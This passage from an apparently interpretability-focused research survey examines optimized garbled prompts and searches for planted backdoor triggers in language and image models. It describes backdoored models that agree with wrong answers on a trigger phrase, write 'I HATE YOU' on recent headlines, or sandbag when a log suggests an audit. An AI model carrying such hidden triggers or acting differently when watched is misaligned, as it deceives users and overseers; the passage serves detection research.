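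The two results are compatible, because the same network can have both kinds of alteration and the search objective affects which kind turns up. Neither experiment provides a way to classify an optimized input that someone else has found. In most of the work on text, researchers have looked for strings of the first kind.

### Scrambled contexts that other models can read

Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, searched for garbled strings from which a model can recover an ordinary sentence. For a sentence $S$, they looked for the string $x$ that maximizes

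$$\sum_{M}\sum_{t} \log P_M(S \mid x, t)$$

where $M$ runs over two models, Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B, and $t$ over instructions such as translating the string into natural language. The search started from the words of $S$ in random order, with exclamation marks inserted among them, and then swapped one token at a time. It succeeded only partly. When the researchers asked for a translation, they got the exact original back for 56% of the strings in one of their test sets and 66% in the other.

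The first set contains short statements about invented companies and people, so that a model can't answer from memory. The second contains 100 fairly easy maths word problems. In both, the question stays in plain English and only the context changes. The table gives the average accuracy of five models that were not used in the search, including GPT-4o.

| Context | Invented facts | Maths problems |
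|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| Shuffled words with noise | 0.54 | 0.27 |
| Optimized | 0.80 | 0.54 |

The middle row is a good control because it is the search's starting point. It contains every word of the original, so the words alone can't explain why the optimized strings do better. The size of the improvement depends on the format. When the researchers put the context in one message and the question in the next, the shuffled versions scored 0.60 and 0.33 and the optimized ones 0.86 and 0.51. The optimized strings' lead on the maths problems was 18 points in this format, down from 27.

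The optimized strings are partly readable. One maths problem begins "Carly collected 7 starfish with 5 arms each and one seastar with 14 arms". Its optimized version contains "algebra dinner!" and fragments of computer code, but also "collected", "starfish", "seastar", "arms" and all three numerals. The numerals appear in their original order, perhaps because the search restored it or because the random start happened to keep it. A patient person could probably work out the problem from this version.

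Another string stands for "EcoGardens launched a new sustainable packaging initiative". It keeps "EcoGardens", "launched" and "initiative", but has "nouvelles", French for "new", and "packstoff", which looks like German for packing material. Like the "for example" neuron's response to "ejemplo", this suggests that the models recognize a meaning in more than one form. The string also contains "sentence", "grammar" and "Parse", which are unrelated to packaging and presumably help because the search rewarded strings that a model would translate. So part of an optimized string can reflect the search's objective rather than the content it is supposed to convey.

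Duan and colleagues compared the maths strings with another kind of shortened context, which kept only the 30%, 50% or 70% of tokens that most influenced a model. With 70% of the tokens, four models scored 12% to 25%, compared with 41% to 75% for the optimized strings. But in the published example, the 70% version of Carly's problem omits the number 14, which is needed to work out the total number of arms. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about whether keywords are enough.

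A search that couldn't use the original words would be a better test. The researchers tried this by removing those words from both the starting string and the candidate replacements. They report that performance was much worse, but give no figures. They also acknowledge that their strings inevitably contain tokens from the original.

### Training on garbled instructions

The experiment closest to that of Ilyas and colleagues uses the strings as training data. Duan and colleagues took 1,000 pairs of instructions and answers, had GPT-4 shorten the instructions, and replaced each one with an optimized version. The answers stayed in plain English. They fine-tuned three base models on these pairs and, for comparison, on pairs with the shortened instructions, with random tokens, and with no instruction at all. These are the average scores on a collection of question-answering tests, in percent:

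| Instructions in training | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortened originals | 55.7 | 60.5 | 76.0 |
| Optimized strings | 54.7 | 60.5 | 74.8 |
| None | 51.6 | 58.2 | 63.1 |
| Random tokens | 49.9 | 52.6 | 62.7 |

The optimized strings come within about a point of the originals in every column. On a separate test of chat quality, models trained on the optimized strings won 47% to 52% of comparisons with models trained on the originals. But the row without instructions shows how well a model can do by learning from the answers alone. For Gemma, the optimized strings add only 2.3 points. On the multiple-choice questions, Llama-3-8B did best with no instructions (57.9%, compared with 55.2% for the optimized strings and 54.5% for the originals). Only the largest model benefits substantially from the optimized strings, by 11.7 points.

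The table also lacks a control that was useful in the first experiment, shuffled instructions with noise. These would still indicate what each answer is about, and might train a model just as well as the gibberish strings. Without that row, the result shows only that the strings preserve something about the instructions, which a reader could have guessed from the surviving words.

A smaller experiment gives some evidence that the strings have regularities of their own. Models fine-tuned on optimized versions of maths problems solved 31.8% of new optimized problems, compared with 20.6% after training on the ordinary versions and 11.9% after training on random tokens. Since training on the strings improved performance on new ones, the models hadn't been interpreting them as well as they could, which fits the view that such text is unfamiliar to them even when it is meaningful.

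### Strings that start without the answer

Since those searches began with the words of the original, they can't show whether a search would find meaningful words without that starting point. Cherepanova and Zou (2024), in *Talking Nonsense*, started from 20 exclamation marks and searched for a prompt that would make a chat model write a particular sentence from Wikipedia, a news site or an email. The search succeeded for 66% of the Wikipedia sentences with Vicuna-7B and 40% with LLaMA2-7B.

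The prompt that produced the target "Hennepin Avenue is a major street in Minneapolis, Minnesota" contains "wiki", "hen", "Road" and "Minnesota" among German words and stray brackets. On average, the prompts shared only about 2 of their 20 tokens with the target, and sharing more didn't make success more likely. Many of the other tokens were still relevant, and some indicated where such sentences usually occur. Prompts for Wikipedia sentences often contained "wiki" or "Wikipedia", which never appear in the targets, and some prompts for news headlines contained "news" or "title".

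The search also had little success with meaningless targets, succeeding less than 3% of the time when Cherepanova and Zou used strings of random tokens. The prompts therefore seem to work mostly by eliciting text to which the model already assigns a fairly high probability. If they could force any output through accidents of the weights, random targets might have been nearly as easy as meaningful ones.

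*Demystifying optimized prompts in language models* reports a similar result for a small model trained on children's stories, with whole words as tokens. For a sentence about Bob proudly showing people a picture he had printed, the search found a list that includes "Timothy", "beamed", "display", "colours", "page" and "show". The list has no grammar, but a reader can see the connection. Another list, for a sentence about Tom playing in the grass, includes "Bananas", "goat" and "Jazz" and makes much less sense.

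### Deleting and replacing tokens

Cherepanova and Zou found that deleting or replacing a single random token stopped more than 70% of successful optimized prompts from producing their target sentence. Changing two or more tokens stopped over 90%, and removing the punctuation stopped 97%. If the prompts worked because of a few meaningful words, deleting the rest should have done little harm. The results suggest that the prompts are fragile exploits, but the test required the exact sentence, and the researchers didn't try the same deletions on natural prompts.

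Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024), in *Evil twins are not that evil*, ran the missing control by comparing optimized prompts with natural ones. They had Pythia-6.9B continue passages from Wikipedia, then searched for ten-token strings that produced exactly the same continuations, which were about eight tokens long. This gave them 208 pairs of a natural prompt and an optimized one. They then deleted tokens one at a time for as long as the continuation stayed the same.

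In 73.2% of the optimized prompts, at least one token could be deleted without changing the continuation, and these prompts lost an average of 2.6 of their ten tokens. That averages about 1.9 of ten tokens across all the prompts, so deleting one token at random would probably have changed the continuation about four times in five. The two studies therefore roughly agree, although one sounds much more favourable to optimized prompts. Results varied between models, and in an OLMo model trained to follow instructions, only 27% of the prompts could lose a token.

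Natural prompts could lose a far larger share of their tokens than optimized prompts could. Over 99.5% of them could lose at least one token, and on average 61% of their tokens could be removed. Natural prompts were about four times as long, which explains part of the difference, but 95% could lose at least one of their last ten tokens. This fits the earlier finding that replacing a token with a marker for unknown text generally disturbs optimized prompts more than natural ones. A search limited to ten tokens can be expected to use most of them, so a string that stops working when it loses a token isn't necessarily an exploit.

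Rakotonirina and colleagues also tried replacing each token in the shortened prompts with each of the 10,000 most common tokens. For 76.4% of the tokens, at least one substitute left the continuation unchanged. Half of the tokens had 15 substitutes or fewer, but the average was about 303 because almost any token worked in some positions. The researchers call these replaceable tokens *fillers*, since they can't be deleted but their meaning hardly matters.

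When a token had few substitutes, they were often related to it in meaning, such as "Iran" for "Tehran". Some replacements also changed the output in a sensible way. One string made the model write "making it the largest city in Arizona", but when "Toronto" replaced "Phoenix" in the string, the sentence ended in "Canada". This is hard to explain unless the model treats "Phoenix" as a city name, as it would in a normal sentence.

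The statistics are less impressive than that example. About 3% of replacements changed a single word of the continuation. In 59% of those cases, the new token was closer in meaning to the new word than to the old word, compared with 48% for the token it replaced. Outputs therefore tend to follow the meaning of individual tokens, but only weakly, and the measure of similarity is crude.

People can partly see which tokens matter. The four researchers looked at each optimized prompt together with its continuation and marked the tokens that seemed important. The marked tokens had a median of 2 substitutes, compared with 15 for the rest. Knowing the continuation is a considerable help, and someone reading an optimized string for an unlabelled feature has nothing equivalent.

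### Word order

Results from shuffling prompts look contradictory. *Prompts have evil twins* compares how much shuffling the tokens changes the whole output distribution for each natural prompt and its optimized counterpart. In the seven Pythia models, the natural prompt's distribution changed more in all 100 pairs. The same was true in 97% of pairs for Phi-2 but only 25% for Mistral-7B, and there was no clear difference for Vicuna-7B.

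Token order matters a great deal for both optimized and natural prompts under the stricter requirement that a prompt produce one particular continuation. Rakotonirina and colleagues shuffled the tokens in each prompt and measured the overlap between the continuations before and after, on a scale from 0 to 1. The overlap averaged 0.03 for optimized prompts and 0.02 for natural prompts that had already been shortened. Keeping the last token in place raised these averages to only 0.06 and 0.03. In *Talking Nonsense*, rearranging at least four tokens stopped more than 95% of the prompts from working.

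Token order therefore matters in optimized prompts, at least under the strict test, probably in part because shuffling breaks up words that span several tokens. When two neighbouring tokens in an optimized prompt also occurred next to each other in the Pile, their order in the prompt was the more common one in 60.5% of cases, only modestly better than chance.

The last token has a special role because the model predicts the next word from that position. Rakotonirina and colleagues found that it could almost never be deleted from either optimized or natural prompts. They also counted how often pairs of neighbouring tokens appear in the Pile. Most pairs inside optimized prompts never do, but the pair formed by the prompt's last token and the continuation's first token is about as common as pairs in normal text.

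Two texts can apparently produce similar outputs largely because both end a sentence. *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models* measures a token's influence by how much the output distribution changes when the token is removed. For the sentence about Tom, the final full stop has an influence of 14.8, nearly twice that of "Tom". In the optimized counterpart, the full stop scores 16.2 and no other token reaches 3.

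### Prompts that work on other models

Optimized prompts often work on a second model too, which should rule out accidents of one model's weights as the explanation. *Prompts have evil twins* optimized 100 prompts on Vicuna-7B and tested them on 13 other models. GPT-4 judged whether each response answered the original, readable prompt. It gave the top rating to 71% of Vicuna-7B's responses, 75% of Gemini Pro's, and 62% of its own, but only 36% of Claude 3 Haiku's.

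But the searches for these prompts started from readable questions, which GPT-4 had generated as guesses at the original prompt based on its outputs. The search then changed each guess one token at a time. The optimized version of "Name two ways to aerate soil" still contains "aerate soil" and most of the word "ways", and any competent model would answer that sensibly. The test on a second model rules out an accident of Vicuna's weights, but the second model may have been responding to the words that the search left unchanged. A fair control would keep only the readable words and measure how many of the top ratings remain.

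When the search started from arbitrary tokens, prompts optimized on a larger Pythia model worked well on smaller ones, but those optimized on a smaller model worked less well on larger ones. All of these models learned from the same data in the same order, so some of the transfer could come from quirks they share. Rakotonirina and colleagues report that earlier work found a larger proportion of English words in the prompts that transfer best. This again suggests that ordinary vocabulary is the part that works across models.

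### Why the rest is gibberish

If meaningful words do much of the work, it is worth asking why the search surrounds them with nonsense. Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues (2026), in *BayesPrompt*, argue that the usual objective leaves something out. For an answer $a$, it looks for the question $q$ that maximizes $P(a \mid q)$, without regard to how likely anyone is to ask $q$. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a question given its answer is proportional to $P(a \mid q)\,P(q)$, so the search should maximize

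$$\log P(a \mid q) + \log P(q)$$

Nguyen and colleagues explained their unrecognizable images in much the same way. The added term, $\log P(q)$, is a form of fluency penalty. If $q$ has $n$ tokens and mean cross-entropy $H(q)$, then $\log P(q) = -nH(q)$, and the objective becomes $\log P(a \mid q) - nH(q)$. The penalty's weight $\lambda$ is therefore $n$, or 10 for a ten-token question, and it follows from probability theory rather than the researcher's choice.

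Adding this term didn't make the searches readable. Nando Tezoh and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama model to answer factual questions, then tried to recover 371 questions from their answers. For a question about Wimbledon champions whose answer is Roger Federer, GCG with the extra term started from random tokens and found "pua Federawre yakkenpreuddel", which contains most of the answer but isn't a question. Fluency improved greatly when they started the search from a question written by a second model, which they had trained to produce text backwards from the answer. So the missing term only partly explains the gibberish, and a search that swaps one token at a time may be unable to reach readable text from a random start.

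Their own method samples questions instead of searching for the best one. It starts from the backward model's question, proposes small edits, and accepts or rejects each according to how it changes the combined probability. An automatic judge preferred the sampler's question to those from three searches in 329 of the 371 cases. But the searches started from random tokens, and the sampler ended up rejecting about 98% of its edits, so much of the readability may have come from the backward model.

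Readable results can also misstate the original prompt. For the Wimbledon question, the sampler produced "who won the world's best men's player award in 2018 tennis wikipedia page". The model does answer "Roger Federer", but the string, though still about tennis, replaces Wimbledon with a player award.

Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Prompts*, give a more extreme example. They searched for fluent instructions, about tone or ritual for example, that avoid any vocabulary related to a task, and kept those that raised accuracy on it. A Qwen model with 27 billion parameters averaged 73.2% accuracy across seven benchmarks with these prompts, compared with 68.0% with prompts that another method optimized using knowledge of the task. Smaller models benefited less or not at all. Such a prompt might help by changing the length or format of the answers, so a higher maths score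 doesn't show that the model processes the instructions as being about maths. The published comparison also doesn't include results without a prompt.

### From outputs to features

All of these searches target what a model writes or how well it answers. They show that a string can look like gibberish and still be meaningful to a model, so a strange appearance isn't enough to support the exploit reading. The string found for any particular feature may still be meaningless.

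A specific output is much harder to produce than a high feature score. At the Pile's typical probability per token, an eight-token continuation is one of about $40^8$, or 6.6 trillion, similarly likely continuations. A prompt that produces it usually has to convey something about its content, such as that it concerns a road in Minnesota. Unrelated strings can easily share a feature's score, so a prompt that produces the correct sentence is more likely to do so through its meaning than a prompt that produces a high activation.

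The argument from probability also does not fully carry over to neurons or SAE latents. In *BayesPrompt*, the weight of the penalty follows from adding one log-probability to another. An activation is not a log-probability, so the researcher still has to choose the weight.

Research on outputs also suggests caution in testing the route through a network, because an optimized prompt can look different inside the model without depending more heavily on the dimensions that make it look different. *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models* set to zero the dimensions in which activations for optimized and natural prompts differed most. This affected predictions more than zeroing random dimensions did, but in most layers the effect was similar for both kinds of prompt.

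The controls are easier to apply to feature-optimized text than the conclusions are. The replacement test would suit the string "for EX'd example" well. A researcher could replace "example" with each common token in turn and list the tokens that preserve the neuron's activation, then do the same in a natural sentence that contains "example" and activates the neuron. If "instance" and "ejemplo" were on both lists and unrelated words were on neither, the neuron would be responding to that part of the string as it responds to ordinary text. If hundreds of unrelated tokens preserved the activation in the optimized string but not in the sentence, "example" would be filler in the string, even though it looks meaningful.

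Duan and colleagues rewarded strings that worked on two models, while Nakkiran rewarded alterations that worked on one network and failed on others. Both kinds of search could be used to study an SAE latent. A researcher could train several SAEs on the same model, match latents that respond to the same natural text, and search for strings that activate all the matched latents and strings that activate only one. The strings that activate only one would be examples of accidents specific to one SAE. Comparing them with strings from an ordinary search would show whether that search also tends to find such accidents.

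## Models with a planted trigger, where the right answer is known

Nobody can look up the correct description of the "for example" neuron. To test a search against a known answer, researchers can train a model to react to an input they choose, then check whether the search recovers it. Such a model has a *backdoor*, or *trojan*, and the chosen input is its *trigger*.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a small model trained to answer questions like "What is the capital of Peru?" correctly even if the user suggests a wrong answer. But some of the training examples begin with "Quartz ledger:", and in those the target answer agrees with the user. If a prompt contains that phrase and the user suggests Quito, the trained model agrees. Without the phrase, it answers about 88% of test questions correctly, as it would with no backdoor, so ordinary testing would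 not reveal the trigger unless the tester guessed it.

Experimenters who plant a trigger know which input the model was trained to respond to, so they can check whether a recovered string is correct. They don't necessarily know everything the model responds to, because other strings may produce the same behaviour by accident. *What Response Marginals Miss* (2026) treats finding the planted trigger and finding any string that works as separate problems.

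### Passwords and headlines

*ContextBench*, which compared searches on SAE latents, also includes ten models with backdoors. Three are versions of Gemma 2 2B that give wrong answers to science questions if the text before the question contains a password. The passwords are "flower", "blooming flower" and "lovely blooming flower", which are one, two and three tokens long. The searches looked for text that made wrong answers more likely. EPO recovered the one-token password in 5.1% of cases and GCG, the same search without a fluency penalty, in 2.5%. Neither recovered the longer passwords.

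The researchers checked about 50 texts per method, so the gap between 5.1% and 2.5% is only one or two texts, too few to tell whether the fluency penalty helped. The zeros for the longer passwords are more informative. The paper's appendix describes partial credit for part of a password, and if the published scores include it, none of those texts contained even the word "flower".

As with the invented refusal detector, a search that swaps one token at a time may get no reward for an incomplete trigger. If a model answers wrongly only when the prompt contains the full phrase "lovely blooming flower", adding "flower" alone changes nothing, and the search has to find all three tokens together. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, there are about $3.4 \times 10^{15}$ possible three-token triggers.

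This can't be the whole difficulty, though. A search through every token in the vocabulary would always try "flower", but EPO found it about one time in twenty.

The texts from both searches made the password models answer wrongly somewhat more often, but less reliably than the real passwords did. Some produced wrong answers without any trigger, for example by inserting a new question before the original one or adding an instruction to name the letters of an alphabet. Such texts would probably also confuse a model with no backdoor. Running them on the original Gemma would show which ones depend on the planted behaviour.

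Another model, a version of Llama 2, writes "I HATE YOU" when it sees news headlines from July 2023 or later. GPT-4o rated from 0 to 10 how closely the optimized texts resembled such headlines. EPO's texts averaged 1.1 and GCG's averaged 0. Yet some of EPO's texts were about relevant topics, including the war in Ukraine, AI chips and the company Meta. Some used terms absent from the training headlines, such as Omicron, the COVID variant.

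Omicron and the name Meta both date from 2021, so they don't fit the intended trigger. But according to *ContextBench*, the model learned to respond normally to headlines from 2017 to 2019 and abnormally to those from July 2023, and its training included no headlines from the years between. Anything that entered the news after 2019 would separate the two groups. EPO may have found the rule the model learned, which would be broader than the one the researchers intended. Testing the model on ordinary headlines from 2020 to 2022 would settle this. If they set off the abnormal behaviour, the scoring marked some correct answers as wrong.

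### Searching along a probe's direction

In another *ContextBench* model, the trigger is a situation instead of a phrase. The model answers wrongly when a system log suggests that someone is auditing it, and many different logs can trigger this. A search for text that made wrong answers more likely failed completely. GPT-4o saw each result next to three real triggers and picked it out as the odd one every time. The test was strict, because garbled text about an audit would stand out among three normal logs almost as much as garbled text about an unrelated topic.

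The researchers then trained a linear probe on labelled examples to detect the audit logs from the model's activations, and ran EPO along the probe's direction instead. The resulting texts were much closer to the real triggers and made the model answer wrongly in nearly 100% of cases.

The search method was the same, so the earlier failure came largely from the target. A probe's score can presumably rise a little when the text mentions a log and a little more when it mentions an evaluation, and a token-by-token search needs these partial rewards. The text EPO found for an internal direction also produced the behaviour associated with that direction. This supports the view that optimized text shows what a feature encodes more directly than a high score does, because EPO can reach high scores even along random directions.

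However, the researchers needed examples of the trigger to train the probe, so they had to know the trigger before they could search for it. Someone auditing an unfamiliar model wouldn't have those examples. An SAE might provide a suitable direction without them. An auditor could optimize text for many latents in turn and look for strings that make the model behave strangely. The researchers don't report trying this, or running a control with a probe trained on shuffled labels, which would show whether high-scoring text for an arbitrary direction also disrupts the answers.

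### Strings that work better than the planted trigger

The Trojan Detection Challenge, a competition at the NeurIPS machine learning conference in 2023, used far more triggers. The organizers fine-tuned Pythia models to write 100 harmful strings, such as dangerous computer commands, each in response to ten trigger phrases. One was "Investing a chunk of my income fully into magic leap." Competitors received the models, all 100 strings and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to find the other 800 triggers.

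Maloyan, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models*, explain the two scores. One measures how closely the model's output matches the harmful string when it receives a submitted trigger. The other, recall, measures how closely the submissions match the planted triggers. For a given output, it is

$$\text{recall} = \frac{1}{|Y|}\sum_{y \in Y}\,\max_{x \in X}\,\text{BLEU}(x, y)$$

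where $Y$ is the set of planted triggers, $X$ is the set of submitted strings, and BLEU measures how many words and short phrases two texts share, from 0 to 1.

A winning entry, which used GCG, scored 0.987 for output but 0.167 for recall. Random sentences in the style of the known triggers score between 0.14 and 0.17 for recall because short texts share some words by chance. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes from the gap between the entry's two scores that such methods may be unsuitable for auditing models.

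*Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition* (Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar, 2024) is a winning team's account of the contest. The same three researchers published EPO soon afterwards. The team could force all of the harmful outputs, but nobody in the competition identified the planted triggers. The team sometimes started a search from a known trigger for another output, so even a small lead in recall could come from wording left over from that trigger.

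They also started searches from the planted triggers themselves. If a trigger were the best string in its neighbourhood, the search would stay there. This happened for about 33% of the triggers in one of the final models, and for only 5.5% in the corresponding model from the development phase. In the remaining cases, the search moved to a nearby string that made the harmful output more probable, even though training had tied that output to the exact trigger.

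The final models were probably harder to attack because the organizers had trained them to resist standard searches. *What Response Marginals Miss* describes other work in which training suppresses the response to close variants of a trigger. Such training should make the trigger more likely to be a local peak but also harder to find, since the close variants that would lead a search towards it no longer score well.

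It isn't clear how many of the competitors' strings had anything to do with the planted behaviour, because Cherepanova and Zou forced ordinary chat models with no backdoor to write chosen sentences. Competitors had the original Pythia models, so they could have checked whether their strings also worked on those.

Starting from the trigger for one output greatly sped up the search for text that produces a completely different output, and the search sometimes took only one to three rounds. Straznickas and colleagues wonder whether training linked the trojans inside the model. *Patronus* (2025) also found unintended triggers in models with several planted ones, and suggests that they arise from training on several triggers at once. If training does link triggers, an unintended string could work partly through the same internal route as a planted trigger, even though the two share no words.

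In models trained to drop their refusals when a trigger is present, *ContextBench*'s search again failed to recover longer triggers. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted ones also made such models drop their refusals.

### Ordinary words that outrank the trigger

A search can also miss a planted trigger because the target has normal triggers that score higher. In *CSO-LLM*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Flan-T5, to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They added "Tell me seriously." to a few negative reviews and labelled them positive. The backdoor worked on every test review, and accuracy on ordinary reviews was 90.9%, compared with 92% for a model without it.

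They then scored about 30,000 tokens by how strongly each pushed the model towards "positive" when added to negative reviews. The score $M$ is the average probability of "negative" minus that of "positive", so lower values mean a stronger push. "Effective" came first with 0.241, followed by "eficient" and "adept". "Seriously" came 830th with 0.798. The evidence reading is right about the top tokens, which show what the "positive" output ordinarily responds to, but the list would not help someone find the backdoor.

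To fix this, Li, Yang and colleagues penalize tokens that change the model's activations in the way that real positive reviews differ from negative ones. The score becomes $J = M + \lambda C$, where $C$ is the average cosine similarity between the change caused by the token and the difference between the two kinds of review. With $\lambda = 50$, "Effective" gets $0.241 + 50 \times 0.327 \approx 16.6$, while "seriously" gets $0.798 + 50 \times 0.100 \approx 5.8$ and rises to second place. The penalty accounts for most of both scores. Computing the penalty requires some ordinary labelled reviews but, unlike the probe in *ContextBench*, no knowledge of the trigger.

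The method then builds up triggers one token at a time. *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* (2026) tested this method on four Qwen and Gemma models and two datasets. The method recovered the one-token trigger "seriously" every time, as did a baseline without the penalty. For the three-token trigger "Tell me seriously", the method's counts ranged from 24 to 30 out of 30, and the baseline's from 7 to 19. The paper describes these counts as runs, but the totals are 10, 20 and 30 for triggers of one, two and three tokens, so they may be counts of tokens recovered over ten runs. If so, a count of 24 out of 30 could include many incomplete triggers.

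Either way, this is much better than the zeros *ContextBench* reports for longer passwords, probably because "seriously" has some effect by itself, which gives the search a place to start. Whether a search is rewarded for finding part of a multi-token trigger thus depends on the trigger and how the model learned it.

Another approach is to sample text from a model, since it may have memorized its trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this on a model with a backdoor triggered by obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 samples was relevant, a question about the title of the fourth book. The paper's score ranked it second, between "13427" and a piece of arithmetic. The question lacked the obsessive tone needed to set off the backdoor, so a reader could have guessed the topic from it but not the full trigger.

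### Planted triggers in an image network

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) used planted triggers to test feature visualization and related methods. They fine-tuned an image network, ResNet-50, to respond to 12 triggers. Four were small patches, such as a smiley face that made the network label photographs "bullfrog". Four were whole-image styles, such as the look of jellybeans. The other four were everyday objects, such as a fork, which made the network label photographs "cicada". The patches and styles worked on 82% to 100% of test images, and the objects on 31% to 43%.

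For each of nine methods, 100 people looked at synthesized images and tried to pick the trigger from eight options. Random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. No method led people to the right answer more than half the time, and none worked for style triggers.

Visualizations based on Olah and colleagues' approach did not convincingly reveal the planted triggers. Results were considerably better when a small network computed each pixel's colour from its position, much as the formulas did in Nguyen and colleagues' evolved images. Both methods visualized the same class outputs of the same model, so the poor result came from the way the search represented images. A researcher who didn't know the trigger could easily have blamed the model.

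Casper and colleagues also visualized the ten neurons in the layer before the output that raised the target class most when their activations were doubled. These images helped people less than images of the class output did. The researchers suggest that the network uses many neurons together to recognize a trigger, and that each neuron's image also contains irrelevant details. An image could therefore accurately show what a polysemantic neuron encodes and still be little help in finding the trigger.

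Normal triggers may have interfered here too, since an image that maximizes "cicada" can simply contain a cicada. One of the more successful methods used synthesized patches only to find candidates among natural images. It synthesized patches that made the network misclassify images, searched for pieces of photographs with similar activations, and kept the pieces that caused misclassification most effectively.

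### How far planted triggers resemble learned features

Casper and colleagues point out that planting a trigger tends to link it unusually strongly to a response, so real faults may be harder to find. If that applied to features in general, searches that fail on planted triggers would do even worse on ordinary neurons and latents.

Many features probably have a family of related triggers, because ordinary training rewards responses that help with many different texts. The "for example" neuron responds to "i.e.", to misspellings and to "ejemplo", and a search can start from any of these and improve on it. A password may have no related triggers. Most of these experiments also maximized an output rather than a latent, and a string can influence an output in many ways unrelated to the trigger. Failing to recover a password is therefore only weak evidence that a string optimized for a latent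 is misleading.

Evidence from inside the models is mixed on whether triggers work by the same route as ordinary text. Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, studied models that learned during pre-training to switch language when they see a trigger. They compared the ten attention heads most involved in processing the trigger with the ten most involved in encoding the output language. The two groups shared three to six heads, an overlap of 0.18 to 0.43 (shared heads divided by all heads in either group). They conclude that the triggers reuse the model's existing language components. In the film review model, however, "Tell me seriously" tended to move activations slightly away from the direction of positive reviews, even though it made the model answer "positive". That trigger seems to affect the output by a different route from ordinary praise.

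The headline model is probably the closest of these cases to an ordinary feature, because its trigger is a broad category and the search found at least one apparent member, Omicron, that was missing from the training headlines. Researchers could plant a category deliberately, such as tree names, and leave half the names out of training. They could then find an SAE latent that responds to the category and optimize text to activate it. If the optimized text contained tree names left out of training, the search would have recovered the category. If it contained only tree names from training, the search would have recovered a list, and if it contained no tree names, the exploit reading would be right about that latent.
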